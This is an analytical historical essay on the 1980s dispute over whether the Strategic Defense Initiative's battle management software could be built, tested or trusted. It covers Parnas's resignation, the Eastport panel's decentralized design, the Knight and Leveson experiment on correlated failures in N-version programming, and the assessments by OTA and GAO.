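The newspapers mostly reported a prediction of failure. The Times called the task impossible in its headline. In *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, the Los Angeles Times called Parnas's resignation the first known by a scientist hired by the SDI office, and reported that he was willing to stake his professional reputation on the research failing. "I don't believe anybody is going to build this thing," he said. Another computer scientist, Anthony Ralston, told the journal Science that the software problems "doom it to failure".

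John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that critics of the Star Wars software were claiming an authority they did not have. In a 1985 draft, *Statement on SDI*, he wrote that no principle of computer science forbids a correct program of 10 million or 100 million lines. Some large projects had failed, but others had succeeded, and he cited AT&T's electronic switching program, which had close to 50 million lines. He suspected his colleagues of exaggerating what they knew to support a cause they favored for other reasons.

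Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticized essays he had not read. In a message that Neumann printed, Parnas wrote that his position was the "much weaker and safer" one that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged". He did not deny that someone might write a program that worked, but he argued that nobody could know that it worked or that its specification was right.

Parnas argued that nobody could establish that the software was trustworthy, meaning that it had a high probability of containing no catastrophic error, whatever the actual probability was. This is a weaker claim than predicting that the software would fail, which would put that probability close to zero. A shield could work perfectly in its first battle without refuting Parnas, because nobody would have had good reason beforehand to expect it to work.

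McCarthy's example is a fair answer to Ralston, but it doesn't address the weaker claim, because AT&T could find out whether its switching program worked from the telephone calls people made with it every day. McCarthy did have a point about the public argument, though. Parnas told a newspaper that the research would fail, and in his introduction to the published essays he referred to many computer scientists' belief that such systems "cannot be built". Neither statement follows from the premises in Bowyer's reconstruction.

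Some evidence supported the stronger claim. Herbert Lin, a research fellow at MIT, summed up programmers' experience as "no program works the first time", and the first real use of SDI's software would have been in a war. Peter Karp, who answered McCarthy in the same exchange, accepted that theory could not decide the question and said the public should ask experienced programmers how likely success was. The prediction of failure was therefore an expert judgment rather than a result of computer science, though probably a sound one for a program of this kind.

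Parnas's record counts against McCarthy's suspicion about his politics. By 1987 he was saying he wanted no more contracts with the US military, but he described himself as one of the "voluntarily blind" whose eyes SDI had opened, which suggests that the program changed his politics. He had expected to lose all his military contracts immediately after speaking out and was surprised to keep them.

### What would have counted as success

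SDIO did not contest much of the technical case. Commander Offutt told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not produce reliable software, but said the purpose of a research program was to find better ones and that simulation would allow realistic testing. Charles Seitz, a panel member who stayed, told the Los Angeles Times he was not convinced either way. James Ionson, an SDI official, said the software had to be fault-tolerant, not free of errors, and that if this took another million lines of code, "then so be it". Parnas had already set out the conditions under which he had seen fault tolerance succeed, and Ionson's remark does not address them. An attack would make many parts fail together, and another million lines would contain errors of their own.

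Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent August 13 with the panel, found that its members had taken Parnas's resignation seriously. They accepted that present techniques could not produce the software described in the Fletcher study, and that AI, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem. The minutes of the previous day's meeting described critics as an unpaid "red team". Horning had assumed that the defense needed exceptionally reliable software, but the panel treated reliability as a requirement it could relax to make the problem easier. Some members suggested that the system did not have to work as long as it was a credible deterrent.

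Parnas took his standard from Reagan's speech. To make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", the country would have to trust the shield enough to stop depending on its own missiles for protection. Parnas wrote in the abstract of *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that a shield nobody trusts will not allow the country to abandon deterrence. By this standard, he only had to show that nobody could know the software worked. But a research program can succeed without anybody trusting a finished shield, and according to Bowyer, Seitz emphasized the passage of the same speech in which Reagan ordered a long-term research program to begin eliminating the threat.

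If the aim is only to deter, uncertainty can even help the defender, because a Soviet planner would not know whether the software worked either and might hesitate to attack. Parnas's argument that no one could know whether the software worked does not address this, so he needed a separate argument about the arms race. In the Peace Magazine interview he said that SDI technology would provoke countermeasures and more nuclear weapons, but that is a claim about Soviet behavior, on which a software engineer has no special authority.

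When Denning asked whether the missile defenses built since then had proved him wrong, Parnas answered, "Not at all!" He said those systems were unreliable even against unsophisticated rockets, and that no country had dismantled its intercontinental missiles because it trusted a defense. He would have predicted this, but it is weak confirmation, because governments have many other reasons to keep their missiles and nobody built the shield that Reagan described.

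## The Eastport panel's answer

The panel continued without Parnas. Mohr had reported nine members in July 1985, and eight completed the work. Danny Cohen of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California chaired the panel, whose other members included Charles Seitz of Caltech, computer scientists from Princeton and Berkeley, and a retired Air Force major general. They met for 17 days that summer, and visited contractors and ran small simulations between meetings. In December, under the name Eastport Study Group, they reported to SDIO's director that the battle management software could be built with technology that could exist in several years, but only if SDIO chose the right architecture, meaning how engineers divide a system into parts and have those parts exchange information.

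### What the panel conceded

The panel agreed with much of what Parnas had written. It expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write "10 million lines of error-free code". Its members said that all useful, complex systems contain software errors and that only a war could test a strategic defense at full scale. They also admitted that no law or formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed, so SDIO would have to rely partly on judgment.

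SDIO had commissioned ten early studies of possible architectures from contractors. The ones the panel reviewed started with the sensors and weapons and treated the software as something to add later for less than five percent of the cost. The contractors had closely followed an example in the Fletcher study in which every sensor and weapon had all the information it might need about the battle, although Fletcher's team had warned that it was not a design manual. The panel judged these designs infeasible because they needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

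Parnas and the panel roughly agreed about the designs that existed when he resigned, but they disagreed about whether a different design could avoid the problem.

### Giving up tight coordination

The Eastport panel wanted a chain of command for the satellites, like that of an army, where the commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. It disagreed with an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which had claimed that a missile defense would have to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond.

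At the lowest level, sensor and weapon satellites within a few hundred kilometers of each other would form a battle group, whose membership would change as the satellites orbited. Satellites in a group would share detailed measurements, perhaps 100 times a second, because two sensors viewing a missile from different angles can locate it better than one. About once a second, the group would send a summary to the higher levels, where computers would combine the summaries from many groups.

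This works because missiles move much more slowly than radio signals. A satellite doesn't immediately need details about a missile far outside its weapons' range, so the farther apart two parts of the system are, the more time they have to coordinate.

The panel then studied even less coordination in the boost phase, with each satellite picking its own targets using only its own sensors. Two satellites might then waste shots on one missile while another escaped, which perfect coordination would prevent. The panel's preliminary simulations indicated that the defense would need about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one to destroy the same number of missiles.

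That is expensive, because weapons and sensors made up nearly all of the system's cost, and even the highest estimates put the software at a few percent. The panel expected designers to be tempted to write cleverer programs so that the system would need fewer weapons. It told SDIO to resist this, because the country could end up with a cheaper system that "simply does not work".

In exchange for the extra weapons, SDIO would get simpler programs and a system that engineers could test one group at a time. If every group worked, and no group depended on another, they could infer that the whole defense would work. An error in one group, or a nearby nuclear explosion that wiped its computers' memory, would leave the other groups running.

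Some coordination was still necessary, because commanders needed tight control over the release of weapons everywhere. In midcourse, the higher levels would also predict where the warheads were heading and assign priorities among them, to keep too many from reaching any one area at once. The panel thought this could greatly reduce the number of warheads that got through, but acknowledged that the software would be hard to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on simulation.

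### Sixteen hits in twenty trials

The panel's model for this reasoning was the American nuclear force. Nobody had launched all of it at once, but military planners were confident it would work. The panel gave two reasons. The first was that the missiles were independent. A malfunction in one does not generally cause a malfunction in another, so if testers have fired a type of missile 20 times and hit the target 16 times, planners can expect a similar proportion of hits in a war. The second was that the force was diverse. The United States had bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, so a Soviet countermeasure against one would not disable the others.

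An example shows how much it matters whether failures are independent. Suppose a defense fires 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of a hit, and their failures are independent. The defense will average 80 hits, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4. About three battles in four will end with 76 to 84 hits, and roughly one in 800,000 will end with fewer than 60.

The interceptors could instead share a fault that disables all of them in one battle out of five, and otherwise never miss. The average would still be 80 hits, because four battles would produce 100 hits each and the fifth would produce none. This is a common fault, a single error or false assumption that makes many parts fail together. It replaces a near certainty of about 80 hits with a one-in-five chance of none.

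Twenty separate trials cannot distinguish the two defenses, since both would average 16 hits. Testers could tell them apart by repeatedly firing many interceptors at once, but only if the trials included whatever triggers the fault. If only a real attack triggers it, the interceptors will succeed in all 20 trials.

Independence is a fairly reasonable assumption for offensive missiles. Each one flies to fixed coordinates, and a test flight mostly resembles the real flight. But the panel wrote only that the effects of these forces "are believed to be additive", and that belief had not been tested in a nuclear war. An offensive force can also tolerate more failures, because half of it would still be devastating.

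The battle groups would be independent in that they could operate without many messages from one another, but they could still fail together. They would face the same attack at the same time, and if they all used the same rule for recognizing decoys, one new kind of decoy could fool them all, even if they exchanged no messages. The panel's remedy was to have different companies supply the hardware and software for different groups, so that an error in one company's programs would probably not appear in another's.

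### Simulated attacks on a real system

Where real tests were impossible, the panel recommended using several simulators at different levels of detail. Coarse, fast ones would run many battles to compare strategies, and more detailed ones would run the actual battle management programs. Engineers would introduce errors and destroy simulated satellites to see how well the rest of the system kept working. Separate "red teams" would invent the attacks. The panel did not want all this work done in a single secret facility, because comparing the results of different simulators was one of the few ways to find mistakes in them.

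The panel also recommended "in-line" testing, which means testing parts of the system in their real operating environment. Engineers would send simulated sensor data to satellites already in orbit and simulate the effects of their weapons. They could then test the real computers and communication links in a simulated battle, and repeat the test for as long as the system was in service. Bell Laboratories had done something similar at the Safeguard site in North Dakota.

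In-line tests would probably find many serious faults. The panel noted that complex programs such as operating systems often work perfectly under a light load, then fail when a heavier one produces unexpected combinations of delays. An in-line test can impose a very heavy load, and it can also show that a recent update broke a link between two satellites.

But the simulated data would come from people who had to guess what a Soviet attack would look like, which was Parnas's objection to simulation. Several simulators help only if their builders make different guesses. The panel weakened this advantage somewhat by recommending that the simulators use the same models, so that similar inputs would give similar results. If two simulators contain the same wrong model of a decoy, their agreement is not evidence that the model is right. The panel claimed only that simulation, done with "unprecedented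 thoroughness and finesse", could largely but not completely replace traditional testing.

### Programs that tolerate errors

Since the software would contain errors, the panel wanted a system that could survive them. It distinguished errors that would disable the system from those that would not, and gave the Space Shuttle as an example. Software errors that delayed shuttle launches became famous, but the shuttle had never encountered one in the critical programs for ascent and descent.

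The panel suggested several ways to contain errors. A program can check its own results while it runs and reject values that are physically impossible. It can attach units to numbers, so that adding meters to grams raises an alarm. It can also record how uncertain a number is. A count of 600 launches, give or take 4, implies that several sensors agree, and commanders could act on it with some confidence, whereas a margin of 400 would warn them that something is wrong with the sensors or the software. Programs could similarly rate each other's credibility and restart one that seemed to be malfunctioning. The panel thought mathematical proof might be worthwhile for the code that released weapons, but that keeping this code simple mattered more.

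These measures work best when most of the system is sound and can detect the faulty part. They do little against a mistake that every part shares. One possible protection against shared mistakes was N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The panel recommended larger experiments on this technique and asked researchers to find out whether programmers' errors were highly correlated, since that would be an argument against using the technique. Two computer scientists had presented the first results of such an experiment that summer.

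### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published the full results in 1986. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, explains that the method's expected benefit depends on independent failures. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

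Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers would find the same parts of a problem difficult and make the same mistakes there. They gave one specification to 27 students, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The task happened to come from missile defense. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines.

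Every program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. A program failed a test if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong. They estimated that a million tests would correspond to about twenty years of use if something unusual appeared on the radar every ten minutes.

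The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the million tests. But they failed together far too often. If the 27 programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more should have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests. That is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Three or more programs should have failed together less than once, but did so on 704 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

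Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, measured the angle at one of the points and forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees mean a straight line. One program with this mistake failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Roughly half of all faults involved two or more programs.

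Two programs could also fail together because of different mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults behind the joint failures. Many of those faults seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same difficult inputs exposed them.

Voting made the programs in the experiment much more reliable. Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, an average of about 700 failures per million tests for a single program and about 40 per million for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million tests. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

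### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students thought the experiment was a poor test of the method. They objected that the programs were short, that there were too few acceptance tests and that Knight and Leveson had let classroom programmers work by a "casual programming process". They expected rigorous development to remove most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also cited their own UCLA experiment, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six programs and only one pair was identical.

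Knight and Leveson had good answers to most of this. Their programs were more reliable than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults, but a voting system depends on how often programs fail on the same input, which the team had not reported. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the six programs had less room to differ. The use of students is a fairer criticism, but it applied to both sides. Nobody had shown that professionals would make more varied mistakes, and in the Virginia and California experiment the programmer with the most real-time experience made several of the same mistakes as other programmers.

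The best support for Knight and Leveson came from NASA. A group led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the UCLA critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the group explained why engineers should not simply copy redundancy from hardware. Spare parts help because physical parts wear out independently, whereas software does not wear out and fails because of mistakes in its design.

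Two other NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, described a more basic difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. When a system has to be extremely reliable, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently, because joint failures would have to be so rare that testers could not run the programs long enough to count them.

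Two decades after the first results, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still called the correlation between faults debatable. Another reason few people used the method was that three programs cost about three times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, though these help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

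Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether their conclusion extended beyond the problem they had studied, and their programs were tiny compared with anything SDI would need. But their students had a clear specification that an earlier team had already tried out and corrected, while SDI's contractors would all have worked from the same uncertain estimate of Soviet missiles and decoys. If that estimate was wrong, even programs with completely different coding errors could fail together.

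### The debate at MIT

The Boston chapter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility organized a public debate between the two sides at MIT in 1985, before the panel had published its report. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he attended and that the New York Times and other national papers covered it. He had written about the software problem for The Atlantic that June, in what he believes was the first popular magazine article on it.

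Michael Dertouzos, the moderator, began by describing the defense. When he mentioned that planners wanted "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, some of the audience laughed. Computers in many places cannot easily keep identical, up-to-date records, least of all during a nuclear attack. The panel wanted to remove this database from the Fletcher example, so neither side was defending it.

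Parnas repeated his case, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, spoke on the same side. According to Bowyer's summary in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum said it was impossible to write software for a system whose specification nobody could know in advance.

The panel's reply to Weizenbaum is clearer in the report than in accounts of the debate. The panel wanted SDIO to pay for several competing prototypes, each starting with about 25 person-years of work, and to test them in simulated battles. It did not expect anyone to write the specification first. Each prototype would be an attempt at a specification, which the engineers could revise whenever they found it wrong or incomplete. This is a sensible way to discover what a new system should do. Its weakness is that the engineers could base the enemy's part of the specification only on attacks that Americans had imagined.

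Seitz and Cohen defended the panel's position. Seitz said that engineers understood hierarchies well and that a hierarchy suited the flow of information and the physical arrangement of the satellites. He also said that it divided the software into modules that were easier to build and test. Cohen answered points from Parnas's essays and suggested that the software's size might even become an asset.

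Cohen also brought up the Space Shuttle as a system that needed large and complex software. Parnas replied that NASA could delay a launch until the last second, but the president could not call the Soviet Union and ask it to delay a nuclear war. That difference applies only before launch. NASA could not postpone the ascent once the shuttle had left the ground, and the panel's claim about error-free performance concerned the ascent. A better answer is that NASA had flown the shuttle repeatedly, in conditions that engineers could predict, with nobody trying to mislead its sensors. The shuttle's record shows that a team can keep serious errors out of critical software when it knows the task and can practice it.

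Bowyer thinks Parnas won the technical argument. In his admittedly oversimplified summary, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". The summary may be fair to Seitz's speech, but it understates the panel's case. In its report, the panel gave testing as a main reason for choosing a loose architecture, and its inference from tested parts to an untested whole directly answers Parnas.

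That answer did not persuade Parnas. He said at a Senate subcommittee hearing that his criticisms also applied to decentralized designs, according to the newspaper report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Cohen and Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of Bell Laboratories, strongly disagreed.

### Whether the panel met the objection

The panel made progress on one part of the problem. Much of Parnas's evidence concerned large programs whose parts interact in unexpected ways, and a design with fewer interactions reduces that risk. If a program crashes in one battle group, the others can keep fighting. For errors of this kind, testing the groups separately gives good evidence about the whole system, and firing 20 percent more shots seems a reasonable tradeoff.

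The inference still had to start from groups that worked, and nobody could test even one group realistically. The panel's own figures suggest that a realistic test would be demanding. It assumed weapons with a range of 2,000 kilometers. If the Soviet Union launched its missiles from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers, only about 10 percent of the orbiting force would be close enough to shoot during the boost phase. The few groups over that area would face the entire launch, and adding groups elsewhere would not make their task easier. Testing one group against a few targets would therefore not reproduce wartime conditions on a smaller scale.

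The inference also required the groups to fail independently, and the panel did not show that they would. Every group would depend on the same commanders to release its weapons and, most importantly, on the same beliefs about the enemy. Using several contractors might reduce shared programming errors, though the students' programs suggest that the reduction would be smaller than the panel hoped. It could not give the contractors independent knowledge of Soviet decoys. Of Parnas's six features of the battle management system, the panel dealt best with the size and interconnection of the software and worst with the unknown behavior of the targets.

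How much a common fault matters depends on what the defense was for. The panel promised less than the shield Reagan had described. It hoped that by the first decade of the twenty-first century a defense could be good enough that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure of a successful attack, and that the United States would then not have to depend solely on the threat of retaliation. Even the imaginary defense with the common fault might achieve that. A Soviet planner who knew everything about it would still expect all 100 interceptors to hit their targets in four battles out of five, and would probably not attack. But an American government that had given up its own missiles because it trusted the shield would face a one-in-five chance of having no defense.

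## The precedents officials cited and Congress's technical review

SDIO officials argued that the country had already trusted weapons without complete system tests. They cited the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against air attack. Other supporters of the program pointed to Safeguard and the telephone network. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined these comparisons in its May 1988 study and concluded that no existing system was an adequate model for a full missile defense.

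### The optimists of 1985

In July 1985 John McCarthy drafted a letter about the software dispute to Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson. The draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), pointed out that many programs have parts for emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, and that developers knew how to make those parts reliable. They could simulate conditions harsher than any they expected, or prove parts of a program correct and have a computer check the proofs. McCarthy also noted that the enemy's devices for getting past the defense would need programs that were hard to debug. Uncertainty about software does affect both sides, but a balloon decoy needs far less software than the sensor that has to recognize it.

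The astrophysicist Robert Jastrow, a prominent defender of SDI, suggested that the letter include a line saying people had already tackled problems of comparable length and complexity. The draft cites AT&T's electronic switching program, which reportedly worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end.

By December, McCarthy was looking for quantitative evidence. In his *Statement on SDI* he wrote that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space program than hardware had, and that software was a small part of the cost of most military programs, so SDI could afford to spend more on it. He proposed a survey of how many failures, delays and cost overruns in earlier systems were due to software, but his own evidence was only impressions from "having read the newspapers". The survey would have been useful, but it would mostly have covered systems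 that engineers had operated and repaired, and a low failure rate in those systems would be weak evidence that SDI's software would work in its first battle.

A Senate subcommittee heard from two more optimists that autumn, in hearings published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986). Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, said he saw "no reason why we could not build" the software with existing methods. But in his book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks advised anyone using a new concept or technology to plan on throwing the first version away, because it would be barely usable. Both statements can be true if peacetime tests reveal the first version's flaws.

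Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories told the senators that comparable ground-based systems had demonstrated most, if not all, of the essential features of battle management. He considered the public telephone network the most relevant. According to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, he also complained that some critics demanded perfect software, when a system could compensate for errors.

### Testing the precedents

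A precedent is useful only if people trusted the older system for reasons that would also apply to a missile defense. To check this, it helps to ask whether people used the system every day, whether they could repair it in service, whether an enemy shaped its inputs, and whether its parts were likely to fail independently.

| | Daily use | Repair in service | Enemy shapes the inputs | Independent parts |
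|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone network | Yes | Yes, while calls take other routes | No | Partly |
| Minuteman | No, only test flights of single missiles | Yes, between flights | Very little | Mostly |
| Aegis | At sea, but not against a mass attack | Yes, between engagements | Yes | Between ships, though they share programs |
| Safeguard | For a few months, without an attack | Yes, before an attack | Yes | No, each site depended on one main radar |
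| SDI | Only as a peacetime watch | Not during the battle | Yes | Only if the design made them so |

The telephone network has the best record, and the Office of Technology Assessment explained why. Engineers had about a century of experience with switching systems, and each new system differed only slightly from the last. They could measure the traffic and compare it with mathematical models. If a switching center failed, they rerouted its calls and repaired it, or reinstalled the previous system. People who tampered with the network usually wanted free calls, so they needed it to keep working.

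Some of the network's own engineers rejected the comparison. In a letter to Congress, designers and maintainers of switching systems at Bell Laboratories wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. They estimated that it then has about one error per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a 10-million-line program would enter service with about 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but the estimate suggests that the AT&T program in McCarthy's draft was not typical. The switches also remained interdependent after years of use. In January 1990, a faulty update caused AT&T's long-distance switches to crash one another repeatedly for about nine hours.

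Minuteman is a better precedent for trusting a force never used at full scale, and the Eastport panel had already taken the nuclear force as its model. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that both superpowers based deterrence on missiles they had never tried in war. But single test flights are good evidence for such a force only because each one resembles a wartime flight, whereas firing one interceptor at one cooperative target does not resemble wartime use.

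Aegis's task was more like SDI's because its software had to track many objects and choose targets while an enemy tried to confuse it. According to the office, the Navy considered Aegis dependable enough for service after using it only in tests and simulations, so SDIO was right that the military did not always wait for a battle. But the Navy could test Aegis by sending real aircraft and missiles toward a ship in an exercise. An Aegis failure might also destroy a ship and its crew, a much smaller loss than that of cities, and survivors could report what had gone wrong.

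Safeguard's engineers had worked on similar problems for decades. The office traced the system back to the gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. Tests of the Safeguard prototype showed that the engineers had prepared the software for the wrong set of faults. They had designed the program to allow such changes, so they corrected the mistake within a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 percent of the code. The quick correction is evidence of good engineering, but the engineers learned of the mistake from tests. Safeguard also had no boost-phase defense, and its designers had not meant it to distinguish warheads from the sorts of decoys SDI would face.

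Aegis and Safeguard, the two precedents most like SDI, had no record of surviving a mass attack. They show that officials had accepted this risk before, but not that the risk was small.

Supporters also cited Delta 180, a 1986 experiment in which a spacecraft tracked a rocket, maneuvered toward it and destroyed it by collision. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), the experiment's roughly one million lines of code took six months to write and worked perfectly the first time. This is a counterexample to the programmers' rule that no program works the first time. But the experiment had only one target, and the experimenters chose it and the moment of the attack.

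### The study Congress ordered

Congress used its appropriations law for fiscal year 1986 to request an Office of Technology Assessment study of whether SDI was technologically feasible and whether the defense could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology. It asked specifically about software in the accompanying conference report. Parnas and Seitz both sat on the study's 18-member advisory panel, as did Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for developing Safeguard's software. The office took sole responsibility for the conclusions, so membership on the panel did not mean that Parnas or Seitz endorsed them.

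The office delivered a classified version in August 1987 and spent months negotiating over what it could publish. The Defense Department would not clear the last three chapters, which covered countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself, but the public version still included the detailed argument about software.

In Finding 7, the office wrote that there may always be "irresolvable questions" about how dependable the software is and how far to trust any estimate of its dependability. It saw a significant probability of catastrophic failure (a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance) in the first real battle, which it called "large enough to take seriously" without giving a number. It added that the software might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and that the slow progress of software engineering made much improvement unlikely in the foreseeable future.

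In Finding 8, the office found no adequate model for developing, producing, testing and maintaining the software of a full-scale missile defense. It said the telephone network, Safeguard, Aegis and air traffic control all differed significantly from such a defense. American programmers had experience only with defenses that worked late in a missile's flight. Boost-phase defense would require technologies that nobody had tried in battle, and midcourse defense would probably make the software more complex than any in existence.

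To explain these judgments, the office listed seven characteristics of large systems that people had come to depend on:

- extensive use and abuse
- a predictable environment
- a low cost of failure
- stable requirements
- well-understood predecessors
- a simple design
- disciplined development

The telephone network had all seven. SDI lacked the first five, and nobody could judge the last two because there was no finished design. This qualitative comparison cannot show how likely a catastrophic failure was, but it explains why the office was unwilling to infer SDI's dependability from the telephone network's.

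### Why an average between failures misleads

Engineers often estimate the mean time between failures of a new machine from the failure rates of its parts, usually assuming that the parts fail randomly and independently. A program, however, fails when it receives a particular input while in a particular state, and the failure often spreads to other programs that depend on it. Correcting the error creates a different program, so the old failure record no longer applies.

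For example, suppose the battle management software had run for years with an average of 1,000 hours between failures. An engineer might calculate that it had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing during a half-hour battle. The calculation would be right if the battle produced the same mixture of inputs as the peacetime watch. But a thousand missiles and their decoys might put the program in states it had never been in, and the calculation could not be used to estimate its chance of failing in those states.

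The office acknowledged that researchers could measure a meaningful average by testing a program on random inputs if they had a sound statistical description of the inputs it would receive in use. Engineers can get that description for a telephone exchange by counting calls, but there had been no Soviet attacks to provide similar data for missile defense.

Soviet planners could also make test results obsolete, since each new countermeasure could force programmers to change the software and test it again. After enough changes to a large program, the average change introduces more errors than it removes. The Navy had rewritten one of its combat data systems at least five times since the early 1960s. A missile defense might need a rewrite just when an enemy had found a way past the old version.

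### "Significant" and "likely"

Newspapers reported the Office of Technology Assessment's conclusion before the study was published. In April 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically the first time the country used it. John Gibbons, the office's director, and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, responded to such reports in a joint letter to the Washington Post, writing that a significant probability is not the same as a likelihood.

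This correction was fair, since even a 10 percent chance of losing nearly the whole defense would be significant without being likely. Holmes's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, turned it into a claim that the chances of failure were "remote". The study does not support that claim, because the office had said explicitly that the chance was large enough to take seriously. Officials accept a remote chance of failure in every weapon, and a chance that small would not have needed a warning to Congress.

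SDIO replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. The Heritage Foundation made a fuller case a year later. It accused the critics of assuming a centralized system, and recommended the kind of loose architecture that the Eastport panel had proposed. Its main example was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each find a missile and crash into it with little outside guidance. Private estimates put the software at about 700,000 lines, with no more than 200,000 in each interceptor.

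Smaller programs are easier to test, and losing a few interceptors would not disable the rest. But thousands of interceptors running the same program would share its errors.

Heritage also argued that simulation was a good way to test software because a program processes its inputs the same way whether they come from a real attack or a device imitating one. That is true, and it means engineers can test the same code they will deploy. Heritage expected physical experiments to verify the simulations. Experiments could verify a simulation of a rocket plume or an interceptor's engine, but not one of Soviet tactics.

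Its last argument was that the critics applied a double standard, since the country relied on nuclear missiles it had never launched in a full-scale attack. The Minuteman missile shows that it would be unreasonable to demand a complete rehearsal of every weapon, but test flights provided better evidence for Minuteman than they could for a missile defense.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) could accept more uncertainty than Parnas did because its goal was less ambitious. Abrahamson told the Office of Technology Assessment that neither SDIO nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield. SDIO's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) includes denying Soviet leaders confidence that an attack would succeed among the missions of an initial defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the first phase to stop at least 30 percent of the warheads in a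 massive strike, according to Holmes.

The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that a first phase would have simpler software, and that the risk of failure might be acceptable because such a defense would not change the strategic balance much. It advised against basing a major change in nuclear strategy on a system the country had little confidence in. It also thought a president and Congress might someday decide to trust software that had passed every available test. That would be a political decision, and if deterrence held, nobody would ever learn whether the software worked.

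### A wind tunnel for SDI

SDIO planned to provide much of the missing evidence through the National Test Bed, a network of simulation sites connected to a central facility. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division was in charge of building the test bed. Colonel William Flanagan, who directed development plans there, called it "the wind tunnel for SDI" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electronics For the High Ground* (1986). The military services and other agencies would write and debug simulations of their own sensors and weapons, then send them to the center to run together. SDIO budgeted $462 million for the project in fiscal year 1987 and expected the center to open by 1989, possibly with 1,000 staff. The magazine reported that the project was also meant to answer critics who said that nobody could test SDI.

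The Air Force's first simulation had only six Soviet missile fields and one American satellite, and Flanagan did not yet know how much computing power a complete battle would need. Even limited simulations could show, for example, how much a faster interceptor would help or how many warheads would get through.

Aircraft engineers trust a wind tunnel because they have compared its results with the behavior of aircraft in flight. SDIO would have no battle against which to check its test bed. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that repeated failures in simulation would show that the software was not dependable, while success would give some confidence, though nobody could measure how much. The test bed could therefore have given SDIO much stronger grounds for rejecting a design than for approving one.

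SDIO nevertheless relied heavily on this method. The office examined about $276 million of SDIO's battle management spending, of which $78 million was for simulations and simulation technology. Only $3.1 million was for fault tolerance and $2.5 million for new software engineering techniques. Commander Offutt had defended SDI in 1985 as research that would find better programming methods, but very little of this money went to such research.

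### What the auditors found in 1990

Before deploying a strategic defense, the president was required by law to certify to Congress that it could survive and fulfill its mission. President George H. W. Bush was due to decide in 1993 whether to deploy the first phase. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, examined whether he would have enough information to decide. GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) concluded that by 1993 SDIO might be able to justify delaying or canceling the system, but not deploying it.

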